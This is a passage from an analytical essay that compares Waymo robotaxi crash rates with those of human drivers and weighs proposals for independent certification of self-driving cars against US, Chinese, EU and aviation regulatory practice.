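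The full study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), covers 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers had about 900,000 in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 60% to 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but it had only two crashes there.

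The comparison group is everyone who drove in the same urban areas in the same years, including drunk and distracted drivers. The researchers left out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate. The San Francisco figures for human drivers include Oakland and other places that Waymo did not serve, so the areas do not match exactly.

The researchers also had to make the crashes comparable. People report only some of their crashes to the police, while robotaxi companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage. Three researchers read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted doubtful cases against the robotaxis. Their judgments were still subjective, and the descriptions were often vague or partly blacked out.

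IIHS criticizes the federal data. The 1,692 records it started with described only 977 separate incidents, and about a quarter of those incidents were not crashes, did not happen on public roads, or happened while a person was driving. More seriously, companies have to report crashes but not miles. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, had 50 crashes serious enough to count, but outsiders could not calculate its crash rate per mile. Teoh and colleagues call their method unsustainable as fleets grow and warn that the results may not apply to other companies or new places.

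Waymo's own figures are more recent and cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, again without freeways. They show 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure is based on very few crashes. The published numbers imply that Waymo's cars had about 3 where human drivers would have had 58, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

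The IIHS study and Waymo agree closely on the overall reduction in injury crashes, but they start from very different human rates. In this table the figures for 2021–2024 are from the IIHS study and the later ones are Waymo's:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers, 2021–2024 | Waymo, 2021–2024 | Human drivers, to June 2026 | Waymo, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cities | 1.49 | 0.28 | 3.77 | 0.67 |
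| Phoenix | 1.33 | 0.25 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 0.31 | 6.71 | 0.67 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 0.39 | 2.49 | 0.86 |

Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate in San Francisco is more than five times the other estimate. The company adds an allowance for injury crashes that people never report, and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to have more crashes. For its own cars, it counts every alleged injury. Both sets of choices are defensible, and Waymo's cars have a much lower rate than human drivers under either, but the human rate behind the 82% figure depends heavily on the method. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a paper from October 2026, summarizes earlier comparisons, including one based on insurance claims, which also found substantial reductions.

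The breakdown by crash type is directly relevant to Sifakis's demand for evidence about conflicts. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type*, found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections, with 96% fewer injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. In Waymo's newer figures, its cars had 15 of these crashes, against an expected 404. In the simulator, the open autopilots did worst at intersections. Waymo's software may have faults, but it evidently handles ordinary conflicts at intersections far better than they do.

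### What the crash rates leave open

The merging example is much weaker against these comparisons. Human drivers also spend most of their miles undisturbed, so easy driving lowers both rates. It would bias the result only if Waymo's cars drove an easier mix of roads than the people in the comparison. They may have to some extent, since nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury rate slightly, because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside to be hurt. However, Waymo's reduction in crashes that set off an airbag is also 82%, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

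Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo with human drivers. The IIHS study found no fatal Waymo crashes, but at the human rate one would expect only about one in 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of none. In 271 million miles, one would expect about six. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

The rates also describe only past driving. Waymo combines the crashes of all its software versions, and argues that the latest miles make up most of the total. This fairly summarizes the harm its cars have done, but a faulty update could reach the whole fleet at once, and the average would reflect it only after the crashes had happened. The figures do not cover freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a comparison, or snow, which is rare in the cities included.

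A lower crash rate than human drivers have does not settle whether a car is safe enough, either. Teoh and colleagues note that an average that includes drunk drivers shows how people do drive, not how well they could drive. Waymo agrees that its crash figures are not meant to decide what level of safety is reasonable. It uses its own framework to make that judgment before releasing each version.

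Sifakis has not really answered the crash comparisons. His 2026 discussion of vehicle testing deals with simulated miles and coverage. In the interview with 肖, he said only that American manufacturers publish their own statistics without clear rules for proving safety. Li and colleagues object that distance does not show how well test conditions cover real life, but a working taxi's crashes are counted under real conditions, on the streets where it operates.

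Sifakis gives a better answer elsewhere in the 2026 paper, where he asks whether a machine that passed the human driving test should be allowed to drive, and says no. When a person passes, we assume that they understand the rules and have a picture of the world that will help them in situations the test left out. We have no grounds to assume this of a neural network. By the same reasoning, a good record in Phoenix is weaker evidence of how a machine will cope with a Chicago winter than it would be for a person. This justifies caution when a company moves to new roads or replaces its software, but it doesn't cast doubt on the finding that Waymo's cars crashed much less often than people did on the streets where they were compared.

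## Independent certification in place of manufacturers' own assurances

When a company moves its cars to new roads or replaces their software, somebody has to decide whether they are safe enough. Sifakis thinks it should not be the company. At the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, a yearly meeting of prizewinners and young researchers, he compared carmakers with the aerospace and rail industries in September 2019. Douglas lists four criticisms from the lecture:

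- Carmakers do not design for safety from the start, and they use black-box, end-to-end software.
- They treat statistics as sufficient evidence. Sifakis's caricature was "I've driven a hundred million miles without accident".
- Public authorities let them certify their own vehicles.
- They change critical software through updates, which Tesla may send out every month, "whereas aircraft software or hardware components cannot be modified".

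The caricature is poorly chosen, because a car that really had driven 100 million miles without a crash would be much safer than American drivers, at least on the roads it had used. American drivers have about 190 reported crashes over that distance. The complaint about authorities applies to the United States but not to Europe, where an authority must approve a new model before anyone can sell it.

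Trains show both the appeal and the limits of his comparison. Line 14 of the Paris Métro has run without drivers since 1998, and its developers proved the safety-critical software correct against a mathematical specification. But unlike cars on a city street, the trains run on closed tracks, with doors between the platform and the rails.

### How aircraft software is certified and changed

*Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) lists three approvals from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator: a type certificate for the design, a production certificate for the manufacturing and an airworthiness certificate for operation. Software is part of the design. Developers usually follow DO-178C, an industry standard that the FAA and its European counterpart accept. The work goes roughly like this:

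1. Engineers establish what would happen if the software failed. If the failure could cause a catastrophe, the software belongs to level A, the strictest of five levels.
2. They write down what the software must do, and link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it.
3. At level A they must meet 71 objectives. For 30 of these, someone other than the person who did the work has to check it.
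4. FAA staff, or company employees acting for the FAA, review the plans and the results.

Level A also has a demanding coverage criterion, which requires enough tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose the software lets a pilot reverse the engines' thrust only if the pilot has pulled a lever and either the wheels are spinning or the landing gear is carrying the aircraft's weight. These three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough. A decision with 20 conditions has more than a million combinations, and the minimum is 21 tests.

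This coverage criterion is of little use for a neural network. The program consists mostly of multiplications and additions, with few decisions to cover, and processing a single image runs nearly all of it. Testers could quickly reach full coverage and learn almost nothing about whether the network recognizes cyclists. In a 2019 interview with Calude, published by ACM, Sifakis said more generally that existing standards for safety-critical systems require a model-based approach, which engineers cannot apply to machine learning.

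Aviation has largely avoided the problem by keeping such software away from the controls. The Aviation Week opinion article *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety* argues that the technology to fly an airplane with AI is robust and that certification is holding it back. Sifakis would presumably reply that the technology can't be called robust until someone can certify it.

Sifakis's statement that aircraft components cannot be modified is wrong if he meant it literally, because manufacturers can modify them with approval. FAA rules set a simpler procedure for minor design changes than for major ones. For a major change, the manufacturer has to show again that the affected parts of the design meet the rules. For software, engineers trace which functions the change could affect and retest those.

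Boeing was rewriting part of the 737 MAX's flight-control software when Sifakis gave his lecture. The FAA had grounded the aircraft in March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people. It cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, after twenty months in which Tesla might have sent out twenty software updates.

The 737 MAX also complicates the use of aviation as a model of independence. According to Forum AI's *AI Companies Can’t Grade Their Own Homework*, the FAA had delegated much of its safety oversight to Boeing.

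Winfield (2017), in *Part 1*, points out that safety certification assumes a system that never changes, so a machine that kept learning would invalidate its certificate. Developers can avoid this by training the network and freezing it before release. But each release is then a new system, and someone has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies.

### Who would examine the cars, and against what

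Sifakis makes his most explicit call for independent certification in his 2023 paper with Harel. They write that independent agencies have mostly kept the right to certify critical systems, under standards that require conclusive evidence from models. They want new standards for autonomous systems, with "robust and transparent evaluation criteria", and say that self-certification should be only a "temporary stopgap measure". They also want the law to include the precautionary principle, so that nobody uses a computer for critical decisions without first ensuring that its judgment is safe and fair.

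They do not name an agency, list the criteria or say when the examination should take place. Other proposals are more specific. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) defines certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with regulations. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) summarizes a scheme by De Gelder and Op den Camp in which the applicant submits one specific vehicle, an assessor examines it and advises, and a public authority sets the requirements and makes the decision. Axios's *The case for certifying AVs before they take to the road* (2019) suggested objective criteria, simulations, road tests and third-party review, all before public use.

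Sifakis rejects the human driving test as a way to certify self-driving cars because, he says, it relies on the driver already having certain abilities. These are understanding the world and the traffic rules, being aware of what others intend, and making ethical judgments when something unforeseen happens. He writes that an AI that passes "possesses none of these". He adds that we trust people partly because they are liable for what they do, and that it makes no sense to put a machine in jail.

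He is right that the test is too short and easy to show all this. But "none of these" goes too far for the modular designs he recommends, in which engineers write traffic rules into the planner and the car maintains an explicit model of its surroundings. A court can also fine a car's manufacturer and a regulator can ban its fleet, even though nobody can jail the car. Even an insufficient test can keep the worst candidates off the road. The open autopilot that managed 6 of 14 driving skills in the Michigan tests would have failed.

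### What the authorities require

The law firm Venable (2023) notes in *Automotive News Quotes Ariel Wolf on Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers Self-Certifying Compliance* that the U.S. regulator, NHTSA, does not approve new vehicles in advance. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the agency sometimes reviews those declarations. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. Axios noted in 2019 that there was no performance standard companies could use to certify a self-driving car. Fortune (2024) still found no specific federal regulations, only voluntary guidelines that did not include a driving test.

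So Sifakis's complaint is, if anything, too mild. Robotaxi companies certify the vehicle, but there is no federal standard against which to certify its driving. NHTSA's main powers apply after a car is on the road, when the agency can demand crash reports, investigate defects and order recalls. According to *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars* (Popa, 2026), the government was considering in July whether to stop requiring steering wheels in driverless cars. That would make it easier to build robotaxis without manual controls, but it would not change how well they must drive.

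California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, for testing without one and for public use. A company needs a further permit from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. The department reviews applications but does not give the cars a driving test. It relies heavily on the company's declaration, based on the company's own tests, that the vehicles are safe. The department can withdraw permission, as it did for Waymo's freeway driving in November 2026.

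Sifakis told 肖 that American manufacturers publish their own statistics without clear rules on how to prove safety, whereas China writes rules and checks compliance. He said the Chinese approach may slow the technology but will be an advantage in the long run. 肖 mentions two such measures. In August 2026, China published a mandatory national standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. A draft revision of the road traffic safety law, submitted for review the same month, includes the law's first chapter on self-driving cars. Under the draft, the authorities would hold the manufacturer or importer to account if a car breaks traffic law while its self-driving function is on.

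The contrast is fair for federal rules, but it makes China's system look better than it is. When he praised the system, the standard was more than eight months from taking effect, and Chinese robotaxis were already carrying passengers. The draft law determines who is responsible for an offense, not whether a car is safe, and California has let its police issue notices of noncompliance to robotaxi companies since July 2026. Sifakis also says that nobody has a coverage criterion for self-driving cars. If so, the Chinese standard cannot contain one, and a car that complies with it still lacks what he calls a scientific basis for safety. His post at CaoCao may make him more generous to Chinese regulators than is consistent with his own argument.

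Sifakis leaves out Europe, where the system is closer to what he asks for. An approval authority in an EU country must approve a vehicle type before its manufacturer can sell it, and Regulation 2022/1426 has set EU rules for automated driving systems since 2022. According to Eriksson's *A Laboratory on the Road* (2026), these rules confine each system to an operational design domain, require tests of the whole vehicle's behavior in set scenarios instead of inspections of its components, and rely on road tests and on surveillance after the vehicle is on the market. Eriksson concludes that the approval process never resolves the uncertainties, and that the public become subjects in an experiment that continues after approval.

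Under a 1958 UN agreement, many countries, though neither the United States nor China, recognize one another's approvals. UN Regulation 157 covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to have an approved process for managing software updates, and to go back to the authority if an update affects something the authority has approved. This is much closer to aviation practice than the American system is, and it still lets manufacturers send updates over the air.

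Prior approval can be contentious too, as with Tesla's supervised driving system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The driver must keep watching the road, so the system is not a robotaxi. In April, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, objected in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee meeting in private could allow hands-off driving in cities across the EU based on one country's approval. Member states may vote on the system on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

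### What a certifier could test against

Independent certification removes a conflict of interest. But if no theory provides a coverage criterion, neither the examiner nor the manufacturer can know when the tests are sufficient.

Sifakis proposes building autopilots that examiners can test. In *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Bozga and Sifakis (2024) assume that driving consists of a given set of operations that the car coordinates. Engineers would make each operation safe and combine the operations in a way that preserves safety. An examiner could then check the operations and the rules for combining them.

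Examiners would also need fewer tests if autopilots were rational. Suppose, in a merging test, that each of the two other vehicles can start at any whole number of meters between 20 and 100. That makes 6,561 cases for a single starting speed of the car. If a rational autopilot passes the hardest case, Li and colleagues can infer that it would pass the rest. But the examiner must first know that the autopilot is rational, and tests alone can only show that it is not. Assurance that it is rational has to come from the design, and the team doubts that designers of end-to-end autopilots can provide it. Sifakis's answer would therefore probably exclude software like Tesla's in practice.

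A certifier unwilling to wait for such designs could instead ask for a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. UL 4600, a standard from 2020, describes what the safety case for a self-driving car should contain, but it does not set a minimum level of driving performance. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023) counts UL 4600 among the key standards in the field, but calls the certification of self-driving cars "a work in progress".

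A safety case might include the claim that a robotaxi traveling at 30 mph will stop for a pedestrian on a crossing. If the software takes 0.3 seconds to react and the car brakes at 6 meters per second squared, it needs about 19 meters to stop. The company must then show that the car detects pedestrians from farther away than that, including at night, in the rain and when they are pushing a bicycle. An assessor can dispute any of these steps, or point out that the company left out people in wheelchairs. Laying out the steps makes gaps easier to find, but nobody can be sure the list of situations is complete, so a safety case does not meet Sifakis's demand for coverage.

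The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in *New approaches for automated vehicles certification*, reviewed many other methods that governments and industry were considering. One of the more promising comes from Liu and colleagues, who wrote that no systematic third-party testing program existed and proposed one in two parts. The first resembles a driving license test, with set situations at several levels of risk. The second puts the autopilot in simulated traffic, makes dangerous events far more frequent than they really are, and corrects for this when it calculates the crash rate. The weight of each simulated event is

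w = p / q

where p is its probability in real traffic and q its probability in the simulation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that another driver cuts in dangerously in one encounter out of 10,000, and that the car crashes in 1% of those cases. Ordinary simulation would produce one crash per million encounters. If the simulator makes every tenth encounter a dangerous one, a crash occurs about once in 1,000. Each then counts as 0.0001 / 0.1, or a thousandth of a crash, and the estimate is again one per million. The testers have found the same answer with a thousandth of the driving.

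This method largely answers Sifakis's objection to simulated miles, because the weights specify exactly how simulated events correspond to real ones. He also asks for scenarios chosen through statistical analysis of real traffic. An outside tester can use this method without seeing the company's code. However, the estimate is only as good as the traffic model. If the model contains no freeway closures marked with cones, weighting won't reveal that a car drives into them.

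Authorities could also widen approval in stages. In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) compare this to the testing of new drugs, which regulators approve first for limited uses under close supervision. A certificate would list each permitted use and the context in which it is allowed, such as carrying passengers on city streets in dry weather. Testing would move from the laboratory to supervised trials on hard cases and then to monitored use, and could go back a stage whenever the evidence required it.

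Staged approval suits the crash data, which can establish a fleet's injury rate much sooner than its death rate. If 100 robotaxis each drive 50,000 miles a year, they cover 5 million miles together. Human drivers in the IIHS study had 1.49 injury crashes per million miles. If the fleet had none in 2 million miles, or about five months, it could show by the rule of three that its rate was no worse. For deaths, the same fleet would need 55 years. A regulator could therefore use injury crashes to decide whether to approve each new city or type of road, but would have to accept uncertainty about deaths until the fleet was much larger. People on those roads would bear some of the risk in the meantime, as Eriksson warns.

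Of these approaches, staged approval combined with independent tests seems the most practical, since it can start with existing software. It falls short of the guarantee Sifakis wants, but his own method is not ready, and manufacturers would presumably keep certifying their own cars while regulators waited for it.

### Delay, frozen software and paperwork

Critics of certification worry that it would delay a technology that already prevents injuries. At the rates in the IIHS study, a rule that replaced 100 million miles of Waymo's driving with human driving would lead to about 120 more crashes with injuries. If the cars were twice as dangerous as human drivers, the same rule would prevent about 150. Whether a delay causes or prevents injuries therefore depends on how safe the car is, which is what the certifier is trying to find out. A long wait would be hard to justify for a company with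 Waymo's record on the same kind of streets.

Sifakis accepts that rules may slow development. But in an earlier article, he, Harel and Marron argued that a common engineering foundation could "dramatically accelerate" progress, because developers would no longer each have to work out how to make a system trustworthy. This is plausible, but they offer no estimate of the delay or the gain. A bad accident can also set a company back. Liu and colleagues cite the Cruise robotaxi that struck a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023 and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and General Motors later gave up the robotaxi business. Cruise had the state's permits at the time, though, so stricter certification would have helped only if the examiners had found the fault.

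Certification could also keep faulty software in use. If Waymo had to wait months for approval of every correction, its cars would either keep making a known mistake or stay parked. Regulators can reduce this problem by treating urgent repairs differently from new features, and by letting a company immediately stop using the affected roads, as Waymo did with freeways. Neural networks make it harder to decide how much to retest. In an ordinary program, engineers can often trace which functions a change affects. But retraining an end-to-end network to handle traffic cones may alter how it responds to cyclists, so in principle testers have to repeat all the tests. Running automated tests on every release would help, though modular software would help more.

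Another danger is that officials would examine documents instead of cars. A company can write a persuasive safety case for a poor autopilot, and an authority without its own experts may depend on the company to explain the evidence, as the FAA did with Boeing. To guard against this, testers could choose scenarios that the manufacturer has not seen, and authorities could compare the safety case's predictions with crashes once the cars are in service. This comparison would require the cars' mileage, which American companies still do not have to report to NHTSA along with their crashes.
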